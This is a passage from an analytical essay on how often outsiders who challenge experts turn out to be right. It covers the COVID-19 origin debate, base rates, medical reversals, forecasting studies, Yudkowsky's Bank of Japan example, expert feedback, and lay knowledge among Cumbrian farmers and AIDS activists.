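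The case for a laboratory origin relies more on what the institute was doing. In 2018 it joined American partners in the DEFUSE grant proposal, which included plans to insert a furin cleavage site into a SARS-like virus. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that helps a virus enter human cells. The pandemic virus has one, unlike its known close relatives. The institute did some of its coronavirus work at a safety level that critics thought too low, and its database of samples went offline in autumn 2019.

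But the US defence agency that received the proposal rejected it, and nobody has produced evidence that the institute held a virus close enough to turn into the pandemic one. Another team found the pandemic virus's nearest known relative, BANAL-52, in Laos after the pandemic began.

#### The Rootclaim debate

The most thorough public debate between the two accounts was among people who were not virologists. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' theorem to disputed questions. Rootclaim favoured a laboratory origin, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted. They debated for about 15 hours over three sessions, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin arguing Wilf's side on genetics. The two judges, one trained in microbiology and the other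 in applied mathematics, each spent roughly 100 hours on the case. Scott Alexander recounts the result in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024).

Wilf argued that the virus had circulated unnoticed for weeks before somebody carried it into the market, where crowds and poor ventilation produced the first visible cluster. He said doctors then found patients with links to the market because they were looking for them. Miller replied that officials began to look for such links only on 30 December, after the earliest cases. He added that because cases doubled about every three and a half days, an outbreak that started four weeks earlier would have gone through eight more doublings and been 256 times as large by January. Hospital admissions and deaths were nowhere near that high. Wilf answered that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

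Deigin stressed that the furin cleavage site consists of 12 extra letters of genetic code that appear all at once in a virus otherwise much like BANAL-52. Miller answered that other viruses gain insertions of that length in nature. He also argued that the site is an unusual type that virologists expected to work badly, so an engineer would have had little reason to choose it when a standard one was available.

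Miller's most striking number was 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first show up at the market. He based it on the share of Wuhan's people who worked there. Wilf objected that such extreme odds are rarely justified, because they leave out the chance that the whole calculation is wrong. He had a point, since even a 1% chance that some bias in the search would make any outbreak in Wuhan appear to start at the market would raise the figure to at least 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the evidence would still favour the market, but a hundred times less strongly.

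Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander moved from about even odds to 90% for an animal origin. Wilf, who lost, argues in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that he had given Miller's hypothesis generous probabilities while Miller gave his extreme ones, so judges who averaged the two would lean towards Miller. But the judges said their calculations were secondary to their reading of the evidence, and one doubted that the method suited the question at all.

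The verdict deserves some weight because two careful people followed the argument in far more detail than most commentators on either side. But they heard the same speakers, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent inquiries would. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* is a post by a writer who had favoured the laboratory-origin explanation until reading about the debate. A commenter on the post objects that a live debate is a poor format for such a question. It partly tests who is better prepared, and Miller, an amateur defending the specialists' view, was extremely well prepared.

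#### Where the question stands

Forecasters and scientists, like the judges, tend to favor an animal origin. Alexander reports that a group of superforecasters put its probability at 75%. In a 2024 survey of 168 experts, cited in the encyclopedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, the average estimates were 77% for an animal origin and 21% for a laboratory origin. After more than three years of work, WHO's advisory group of 27 experts found that the weight of available evidence suggested a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). The group could not exclude a leak, because China had not shared early genetic sequences or information about safety at the laboratories. In a later *Nature* article, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

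The US government now supports the laboratory-leak theory. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin, and ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence, describes work at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed" as the source. The surveyed scientists do not widely hold that view. The intelligence agencies themselves have been more cautious. The CIA favours a laboratory origin with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence, and a declassified report covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Report* found no direct evidence of an incident at the institute.

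Newly released records have not settled the matter. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy newsroom that has long pursued the laboratory hypothesis, described a 2020 intelligence assessment released in 2026 (*Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*). The assessment found that the institute had the means to produce such a virus, but not that it had done so. In November 2026 the same newsroom published Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, about a retired officer who disputes the government's claim that it cannot release more.

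An animal origin is therefore better supported than a laboratory accident, but neither is proven. The critics were right that scientists and journalists had no grounds in 2020 for treating a laboratory accident as absurd, though this does not show that one happened.

### What people could have seen at the time

Credentials would not have separated the good objections from the bad ones in 2020. Raoult and the three professors who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration had better credentials in medicine or epidemiology than Tabarrok or most of the aerosol scientists. Official resistance would not have separated them either, because all the objections met it. Nor would looking for cheap and simple ideas, since both hydroxychloroquine and opening a window fit that description.

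People could have judged these objections better by asking whether the critic had found a mistake in the specialists' reasons that others could check. Anyone with a physics textbook could confirm that a five-micron particle does not drop to the floor within seconds. Specialists doubted hydroxychloroquine because the Marseille study was tiny, had no random assignment and left out the patients who did worst, and the drug's supporters never answered those criticisms. Epstein, also a critic of the specialists, made a checkable mistake in his own calculation.

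The advocates of delayed second doses also estimated the protection from a single dose, which mattered most to their argument, so opponents could dispute the figure. The Great Barrington Declaration gave no such estimate for shielding, even though its whole plan depended on it.

Masks fit the pattern least well, because the evidence for them was also thin in March 2020. The argument in their favour was that a mistake would be easy to reverse. People could stop wearing masks if they proved useless, just as a country that delayed second doses could return to the old schedule. But a country that let the virus spread among the young and then found that it could not shield the old could not undo the infections. Hydroxychloroquine fell between these cases, since it can disturb the heart's rhythm and the rush to buy it left some lupus patients short of the drug.

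These features were chosen after the results were known, so they look more reliable than they would have seemed in March 2020, and half a dozen cases are too few to test them. They also don't settle the origin of the virus. The critics' question about it was reasonable, but the records and samples that might have answered it were in China.

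## How often do outsiders turn out to be right?

Nobody kept a record of all the objections critics raised during the pandemic, and no such record seems to exist for other fields. People who believe outsiders are often right therefore tend to argue from famous cases, such as Galileo or Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move decades before most geologists agreed.

*They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, gives the standard reply that even if the establishment has ridiculed some people with great ideas, it does not follow that the people it ridicules have great ideas. According to the post, such cases almost never happen, and Wegener is about the only possible modern example its writer can think of. There have been at least a few others, but the logical point holds however many there were.

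Anyone who compiles a list of vindicated mavericks starts with ideas that turned out to be right and looks for people who once rejected them, so the list leaves out critics who were just as confident and unpopular but wrong.

### A base-rate calculation

An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose outsiders raise 1,000 objections to what specialists do, and 10 are sound, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that a promising sign, such as a specific error that other people can check, appears in 8 of the 10 sound objections and in 99 of the 990 unsound ones.

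| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with the sign | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Objections without it | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |
| All objections | 10 | 990 | 1% |

The sign appears in 80% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds that an objection is sound by 8. But the odds started at 1 to 99, so an objection with the sign still has only a 7.5% chance of being sound. A list of vindicated mavericks includes only sound objections, so its readers see the sign in 80% of cases and may conclude that an objection with the sign has an 80% chance of being sound.

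Ridicule is no sign at all if specialists ridicule sound and unsound objections equally often.

The answer also depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 objections were sound, and the sign still appeared in 80% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, 80 of the 170 objections with the sign would be sound, or 47%. So two people can agree about what makes an objection look promising but disagree about whether to believe it, because they assume different base rates.

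An objection that is probably wrong may still be worth testing. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Scott Alexander imagines a box that produces ideas as good as Einstein's. He thinks the box would be immensely valuable even if only 1% or 0.1% of its ideas were right, because people could test them. In the first example above, someone would have to test about 13 objections with the sign to find a sound one. That is worthwhile if each test takes an afternoon, but not if each needs a clinical trial.

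Counting today's contrarians instead of past heroes produces the opposite error, an underestimate of how often outsiders are right. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* looks closely at one contrarian claim after another and finds that the case for it falls apart. But there is a good explanation in the discussion of the post for why this might happen even if contrarians were often right. Those who are correct and argue well persuade people, so their views stop being contrarian. Few people now consider it contrarian, for example, to say that many small psychology studies are unreliable.

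### Ten names from one list

In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Alexander checked a popular list of scientists said to have been ridiculed and later vindicated. He took the first ten entries from the roughly alphabetical list and counted those that fit that description.

| Entry | What Alexander found | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius (charged atoms in solutions) | His examiners were unconvinced, but leading chemists were soon competing to work with him | None |
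| Alfvén (electrically charged gas in space) | Astronomers ignored him for about 30 years | Full |
| Baird (television) | No sign that scientists called him a swindler, and everyone accepted the invention within a year | None |
| Bakker (warm-blooded dinosaurs) | He learned the theory from his professor | None |
| Bardeen and Brattain (transistor) | Their boss stopped one line of work, but nobody ridiculed them | None |
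| Bretz (a vast ancient flood in Washington State) | Geologists scorned him for decades | Full |
| Chandrasekhar (black holes) | One eminent astronomer attacked him, but other physicists quietly backed him | Half |
| Chladni (meteorites) | His theory was well regarded within ten years | Half |
| Crick and Watson (DNA) | They were told to stop because of academic politics, but nobody ridiculed them | None |
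| Doppler (the Doppler effect) | Another scientist confirmed the effect within three years, and Doppler died famous | None |

The total is three out of ten. Most of the other seven had faced doubt only briefly, had allies, or kept the respect of their colleagues for other work. Alexander's rough impression is that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely took as long as thirty.

The score depends on whether the list is meant to show ridicule or any serious resistance. According to the list, nobody ridiculed the scientists who worked on the transistor and DNA, but they are included because somebody in charge told them to stop. If any serious resistance counts, the total rises to about five. But particular managers blocked those two ideas, whereas geologists as a profession rejected Bretz's flood.

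William Beaty, the engineer who compiled the list, responded to the audit, and Alexander replied. In a later editorial, Beaty (2024) says that legitimate researchers at the frontiers of science are outnumbered by a large population of "True Believers", and that no method exists for telling the two apart. So even he does not think that most people who defy orthodoxy are right.

Alexander's scores for ten entries are weak evidence. He set no scoring rule in advance, nobody else scored the entries, and he relied partly on Wikipedia and short online biographies. A short biography of Doppler could easily leave out an old quarrel. Alexander also says that he had recently come to trust scientific consensus more, so he had a view to defend. A historian might change several of the scores, but even ten out of ten would not show how many mavericks were wrong. Nearly all the people in the table were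 trained scientists working in or near their own field, so we can learn little about laypeople from their successes.

Alexander describes a mistake of his own that could inflate any outsider's record of being right. In 2009 he noticed that many published scientific results do not hold up, and he thought others had missed this failure of modern science. He was right about the problem, but scientists had not overlooked it. The researcher John Ioannidis had published a famous paper on it in 2005, and in a later *Nature* poll 90% of scientists called it a crisis.

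### Medical practices that failed their tests

Medicine provides a better count, because researchers sometimes test treatments that doctors already use. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. They called the result a reversal if the practice proved no better than a lesser therapy. Of the 363 articles, 146 (40%) found a reversal, 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

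The 40% figure can't be applied to all of medicine, because researchers have more reason to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Other counts are lower. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so the share among trials of established practices was about 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 495 cancer trials, or about 13%.

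Some of the reversals are uncertain. In one trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues list, 9.4% of pregnant smokers who used nicotine patches quit, compared with 7.6% of those given a placebo. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit. Other reversals are clearer. Stroke patients who wore long compression stockings developed clots in their deep veins about as often as those who did not (10% compared with 10.5%), and more of them had harmful side effects (5% compared with 1%).

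An outsider who said twenty years ago that doctors were using treatments that didn't work would have been right, but medical researchers ran the trials that proved it and published them in medical journals. The funding of these trials gives some support to distrust of industry. Companies alone paid for only 9% of the trials Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that overturned an established practice, although industry-funded research made up 35% to 49% of registered trials.

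A critic can be right about some expert errors just by rejecting everything. Someone who had rejected all 363 practices in Prasad's sample would have been right at least 146 times, but also wrong at least 138 times, and patients who listened would have given up treatments that worked.

Prasad and colleagues also classified 981 articles about new practices, and 756 of them (77%) found the new practice better than the standard one. That percentage overstates a typical idea's chance of success, because many weak ideas fail in earlier tests and never reach a leading journal. But it shows that medicine regularly finds and tests better options.

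Treatments that don't require a doctor can also fail. Vitamins, supplements and foods account for 53 of the 396 reversals. In another of the trials, 470 adults on a weight-loss programme either wore an activity tracker or recorded their exercise on a website. Over two years, those with the tracker lost 3.5 kilograms and the others lost 5.9.

### Experts and laypeople as forecasters

Forecasts allow a direct comparison because experts and laypeople can answer the same questions and later see who was right. In the best-known study, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions about political and economic events from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that people often cite this study as evidence that experts cannot beat random guessing.

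The full results are worse for outsiders. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins explains that the experts typically divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth. They barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, did no better in their own specialities than outside them, and lost to simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. But they clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who did terribly. Someone who reads that experts are hopeless forecasters and decides to rely on their own judgement instead will probably do worse than the experts.

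The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2007), objects that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions he considered too easy and offered no absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent. Experts would have looked much better if he had included these. This is a fair defence against the comparison with chance, but it doesn't explain why simple formulas beat the experts. The experts also answered anonymously and had little to gain from being accurate, so the study may not show the best they could do.

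In later tournaments, which began in 2011, volunteers forecast events for a research agency of the US intelligence services. The agency scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance received a penalty of 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. The superforecasters were the top 2% on Tetlock's team. They worked together in elite groups and performed just as well the following year.

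The popular claim that these amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% is a misconception, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The figure came from comparing the analysts' prediction market, in which people trade bets on events, with the best of several formulas for combining the volunteers' forecasts. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts', and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The review found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Superforecasters are also a poor model for the typical outsider, because researchers chose them for their track records.

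#### Forecasts of the pandemic

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to make four predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The table gives the median answers, including those of the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

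| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Later estimate | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Experts' and laypeople's median forecasts of deaths were both far too low, and the experts' were only modestly closer. The experts did much better at estimating the number of infections and how deadly each one was. Laypeople greatly underestimated the number of infections and greatly overestimated the risk of dying from one. These errors push a forecast of deaths in opposite directions, which may be why laypeople's forecasts of deaths were not much worse than the experts'.

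Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number. For deaths, 39 of 108 experts (36%) and 169 of 1,757 laypeople (10%) gave a range that contained it, so experts were nearly four times as likely to be right. But because far more laypeople took part, they made up about 81% of the people who were right. Anyone who saw only those people could easily conclude that the public had understood the pandemic better than the experts.

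#### Forecasts of social change

Experts had less of an advantage in predicting social change. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave 86 teams of scientists more than three years of American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams chose which measures to forecast and predicted each one month by month for the year from May 2020. A group of 802 laypeople made the same kind of forecast from the same data.

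Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the laypeople. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers. They beat all three simple statistical benchmarks on only one measure. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams and newer data, they beat all three benchmarks on five measures. Scientists with expertise in the particular subject were more accurate than those without it.

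The first year of a pandemic was unusually hard to predict, and giving laypeople the data removed one of the experts' normal advantages. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt a social scientist's confident prediction about society, though a much weaker reason to accept an outsider's prediction, since the outsiders did no better.

Forecasting also tests only part of what experts know. A civil engineer may be unable to predict next year's building costs but still know why a site in Richmond needs a heap of sand.

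### Wrong experts, right critics and working alternatives

People often confuse three rates when they make claims about outsiders: how often experts are wrong, how often a given critic is right when the experts are wrong, and how often the critic's own alternative works. The medical reversals measure only how often tested practices fail, not whether any particular critic had identified those practices or had anything better to offer.

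Suppose that experts are wrong about 30% of the practices a critic attacks, that the critic correctly identifies the mistake in half of those cases, and that the critic's replacement then works in one case out of five. With these invented figures, the share of attacks that end in a correct criticism and a working replacement is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%.

The critic could truthfully say that the experts are wrong nearly a third of the time, and listeners might take this as support for a replacement that will almost certainly fail.

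The American journalist Gary Taubes is an example of a critic whose objections held up better than his own theory. In *Good Calories, Bad Calories* he attacked the standard advice to avoid fat and count calories, and argued that carbohydrates were the main cause of obesity. Alexander judges in Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* that several of the criticisms were right. Much of mainstream nutrition science has since relaxed its warnings about fat and dietary cholesterol, become stricter about sugar, and turned its attention to how the body regulates hunger. But Taubes's main theory, that low-carbohydrate diets could solve the obesity epidemic, has done badly, because such diets don't seem to help people lose much more weight than other diets. Alexander is a psychiatrist, not a nutrition researcher, and one of his readers cites a review in which low-carbohydrate diets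 did slightly better than low-fat ones, though a slight advantage would still fall far short of what Taubes promised.

It is also unclear how much of the successful criticism was Taubes's own. He said that he was passing on researchers' work, and his most controversial ideas had earlier advocates, such as the diet doctor Robert Atkins. Alexander thinks that some specialists already accepted the correct parts, but that official guidelines barely reflected them and most doctors and journalists had never heard of them. If so, Taubes was right that the public was getting bad advice, and it was useful to publicize the specialists' findings, but he had not discovered something they had all missed.

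Alexander suggests that the temperament that leads people to challenge a field where it is wrong also leads them to challenge it where it is right. Taubes, for example, went from arguing that fat had an undeservedly bad name to arguing that people could eat as much of it as they liked and stay slim. Replacing the old advice was also harder than criticizing it. Taubes needed only to find a mistake in it to show that it was faulty, but his replacement had to be right about what makes people fat and work for people who tried to follow it.

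## Under what conditions are outsiders right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of epistemic modesty, once endorsed Taubes's theory of obesity and later counted it among the contrarian claims he had got badly wrong, but he still thinks outsiders can often tell where experts are likely to fail. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) advises them to look at incentives, especially whether anyone who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so. Other research suggests that experts are also likely to fail in fields where they get little feedback, on questions that depend on facts only people on the spot know, and on problems that need skills from another field.

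### Mistakes that nobody gains by fixing

Yudkowsky starts with efficient markets, in which nobody can use available information to predict whether a price will rise or fall. If traders could see that Microsoft's share price was too low, they would buy shares until it no longer was.

A mistake is exploitable if someone who notices it can profit from it, and some mistakes are not. During the 2016 presidential election, the betting site PredictIt at one point gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger Betfair gave her 80%. Betting on Clinton at PredictIt and Donald Trump at Betfair would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar if either won, a return of 25%. But Americans could not legally use Betfair, and PredictIt capped each bet at $850 and took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Yudkowsky calculated that after tax he could expect to make little more than $30 by buying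 Clinton shares at PredictIt. At least one of the prices was wrong, but the profit was too small to make correcting it worthwhile.

Yudkowsky uses "adequate" for a similar idea outside markets. A system is adequate at doing a task for a given cost if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do it that cheaply. Medicine would be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every known way of doing so were already in use.

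He illustrates inadequacy with a simple model of research. Suppose scientists want papers that others will cite, and funders want prestige. No one will study a cheap treatment that would bring neither citations nor prestige, even if it would save many lives. A scientist who cares only about saving lives can't find a funder, and a funder with the same goal can't find a scientist. Even if everyone in the system is clever and hard-working, an outsider may still see something useful they have left undone.

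In a later chapter, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide do not benefit from a better decision. Sometimes the people who know what is wrong can't convince those who would have to act. And sometimes the system is in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, though everyone might gain if they all changed together.

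### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is Japan, where prices had been flat or falling for much of the time since the late 1990s. He thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Employers find it hard to cut wages, so they tend to hire fewer people when prices fall. Creating more money could help unemployed people find work again. Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, took the argument from economists' blogs, chiefly Scott Sumner's, and trusted it partly because he had seen some of these bloggers make correct predictions.

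Yudkowsky argues that the Bank's costly mistake could persist because only the Bank could correct it. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and investors who agreed with Sumner could not profit, because share prices already reflected the bad policy.

This removes one reason for trusting the Bank, but it does not show that the Bank was wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that, on his account, competent governors would not have been surprising either, so the case against them had to come from economics. One of his readers also pointed out that the incentives don't explain why the governors resisted when Japanese governments pressed the Bank to create more money. Governors with nothing at stake should have given in. They may have sincerely believed in their policy, or feared losses on the bonds they would have to buy.

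In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began buying government bonds on a huge scale, with the support of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky writes that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of decline. He took this as proof that a lack of money had kept the economy far below its capacity, and he estimated that trillions of dollars were at stake.

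Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked these claims against official data. Real GDP did grow by about 2.0% in 2013, but it had not been falling beforehand, except during the global recession that followed the financial crisis. Barnett saw no clear change in the trend of output or unemployment after Kuroda took over. Inflation also stayed below the Bank's 2% target until 2022, apart from a brief jump in 2014 that almost certainly came from a sales tax increase. Barnett does not think the Bank was wrong to create more money, but he objects that Yudkowsky presented the case as one in which events had proved Yudkowsky right.

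When asked, Sumner agreed that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive but thought the policy had helped. He expects extra money to raise output only temporarily, so he would not look for a lasting change in the growth rate. The growth of Japan's working-age population had also slowed sharply, which should have lowered economic growth, so a steady trend could conceal a benefit. He added that unemployment fell well below its 2006 level, and that the economy coped better with the 2014 tax increase than with an earlier one in 1997. These are good reasons not to draw strong conclusions from a graph, but they support a modest benefit rather than the dramatic one Yudkowsky described.

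Others defended Yudkowsky by saying that Japan never fully tried the policy. They argued that the Bank needed to create enough money to raise inflation, and since inflation hardly moved, his prediction is untested. Barnett replied that if the old policy had cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had a noticeable effect. The defence also contradicts Yudkowsky's own claim that the test took place and that he passed it. And unless the theory's supporters say in advance how much money is enough, they can explain any disappointing result by saying that the Bank did too little, so no result can count against the theory.

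Later estimates help with the size of the effect. The Bank's own review put it at between 1.3% and 1.8% of GDP, according to investingLive (2024). A study by Bank staff, which The Japan Times (2024) reported, also gave 1.8% as the upper figure, averaged over the 11 years to early 2024. If we take Japan's GDP as $5 trillion a year, the total gain over that period is between

$5 trillion × 0.013 × 11 ≈ $0.7 trillion

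and

$5 trillion × 0.018 × 11 ≈ $1 trillion.

This is a lot of money, so the critics of the old policy probably had a point, though the sum falls short of "trillions". The estimate may also be too high, since the Bank was assessing itself. Economists quoted in another article in The Japan Times (2024) said the review had paid too little attention to side effects, such as looser control of government spending and delays in restructuring weak industries. In some outside estimates, the effect on output is almost zero. The Bank's governor, Ueda (2024), was also cautious, saying in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* that such measures had raised activity and prices "to some extent". He attributed the low inflation partly to the number of women and older people who took jobs, which held wages down.

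Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of experts, not devising the better policy himself, and he acknowledges that Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank. He considers this kind of choice far easier than making a discovery, and expects most people to improve substantially on existing knowledge at most twice in their lives, even with years of work. But choosing is still hard. He may have picked the right economist, but he misread the evidence on how much good the policy had done.

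### Experts who get little feedback

Even experts with strong incentives to be right can't improve if they never learn when they are wrong. Psychologists used to disagree about whether experience produces good judgement. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of the disagreement to which experts the researchers had studied. Researchers who found poor judgement had mostly studied people who assess human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had studied people who deal with stable things, such as physicists. The table lists some of the professions in his review.

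| Good judgement | Poor judgement | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) explains the pattern. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions: the situation must contain cues that predict what will happen, and people must have had enough chance to learn them. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

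Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Questioning them about particular cases revealed a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in medical books. A stockbroker fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

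Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which of his patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and his correct predictions would have felt to him like skill.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, a later review by Larrick and Feiler, likewise concludes that experts need immediate and accurate feedback on a predictable task. The same person may get such feedback on one part of the job but not on another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud, so it makes little sense to ask whether auditors in general are reliable.

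Poor feedback is a reason to doubt experts, but not a reason to trust an outsider's hunch, since the outsider usually gets even less feedback. In fields with poor feedback, formulas tend to beat experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical rules, and the rules were more accurate in almost all of them. Lewis Goldberg later built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied each clinician's own rules consistently.

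Outsiders used this to their advantage in baseball. Kahneman and Klein note that scouts paid too much attention to how a player looked and too little to some things that matter. A scout might wait years to learn whether a teenager had become a good professional, and by then many other things had affected the result. Bill James, who wrote about baseball statistics while working as a night watchman, had no experience as a scout, but he could check his ideas against decades of published results. He argued in the 1970s and 1980s that teams misjudged which players helped them win. One undervalued skill was getting on base, including by walks. The Oakland Athletics took up such ideas, and in 2002 they won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, with about a third of the payroll.

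### Knowledge from the spot

Outsiders sometimes know facts about their own work or illness that specialists cannot easily learn. In early May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government first said there was no risk to health. In June it restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and said three weeks should be enough.

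The scientists expected contamination to fall quickly because clay soils bind caesium and keep it out of plants. But much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, which lets grass take up caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. Restrictions lasted far longer than planned. According to edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected*, they still covered about 232,000 sheep on 389 British farms when a paper in *Nature* reported that contamination was declining much more slowly than before. The Food Standards Agency reports that controls ended in Northern Ireland in 2000 and in Scotland in 2010. The last controls, in Cumbria and Wales, ended in 2012.

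The sociologist Brian Wynne used interviews with the farmers to study why they lost confidence in the scientists (*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, 1992). Officials advised them to keep their sheep on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there was too little of it and that they would need it later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would bind the caesium. The farmers objected that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, which would spoil the comparison, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

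Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor caught fire in 1957. Scientists said they could recognise the Chernobyl caesium by its isotope mix, but later measurements indicated that roughly half of the total came from older sources, including weapons tests and the fire. The farmers were partly right, though they could not measure this themselves.

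The farmers knew their sheep and their land, but not how caesium behaves in soil. Other critics repeated the mistake the official scientists had made in 1986, which was to rely on evidence from the wrong kind of soil. In 1988 a landowners' association claimed that caesium could leave the ground only through erosion. According to Hansard (1988), the government replied that this claim rested on an American study of silt loam, which was of little use for understanding upland peat.

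Wynne argues more broadly that people judge scientific advice partly by how the institutions behind it behave. The farmers resented the scientists' certainty as well as their mistakes. Collins and Pinch (2009), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a local representative of the farmers' union: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

AIDS activists in the United States had a different kind of local knowledge. They knew how patients behaved in drug trials. The first large trial of the drug AZT gave it to 145 patients and a placebo to 137. Researchers stopped the trial in 1986, after 19 people in the placebo group and one in the AZT group had died. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how some participants in the early trials had their capsules analysed to find out what they were getting, and shared the real drug with others.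 Sharing reduces the difference between the two groups, which is what a trial is supposed to measure.

AIDS activists argued that clinical trial rules were cruel to dying patients and also produced bad science, because patients would not obey them. They wanted researchers to allow participants to take other medicines and to admit a wider range of patients. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how the activists came to be taken seriously. They learned the language of virology and statistics, and they could speak for the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers. They also took a side in an existing debate among medical statisticians about whether trials should use carefully selected patients or patients like those doctors ordinarily treat. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees that planned government trials, and many of the rules had changed.

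The activists' judgement of particular drugs was less reliable. They campaigned for access to dextran sulfate, which patients were importing from Japan, until a 1989 study found that the body absorbs hardly any of it when people take it by mouth. In 1993 a European trial reported that starting AZT early did not prolong life, and some activists who had pushed for faster approvals began asking for larger and longer trials. By then the leading activists had spent years studying the subject and were no longer fully outsiders, so their success is little evidence that people who have only read briefly about a disease are likely to be right.

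### Skills from another field

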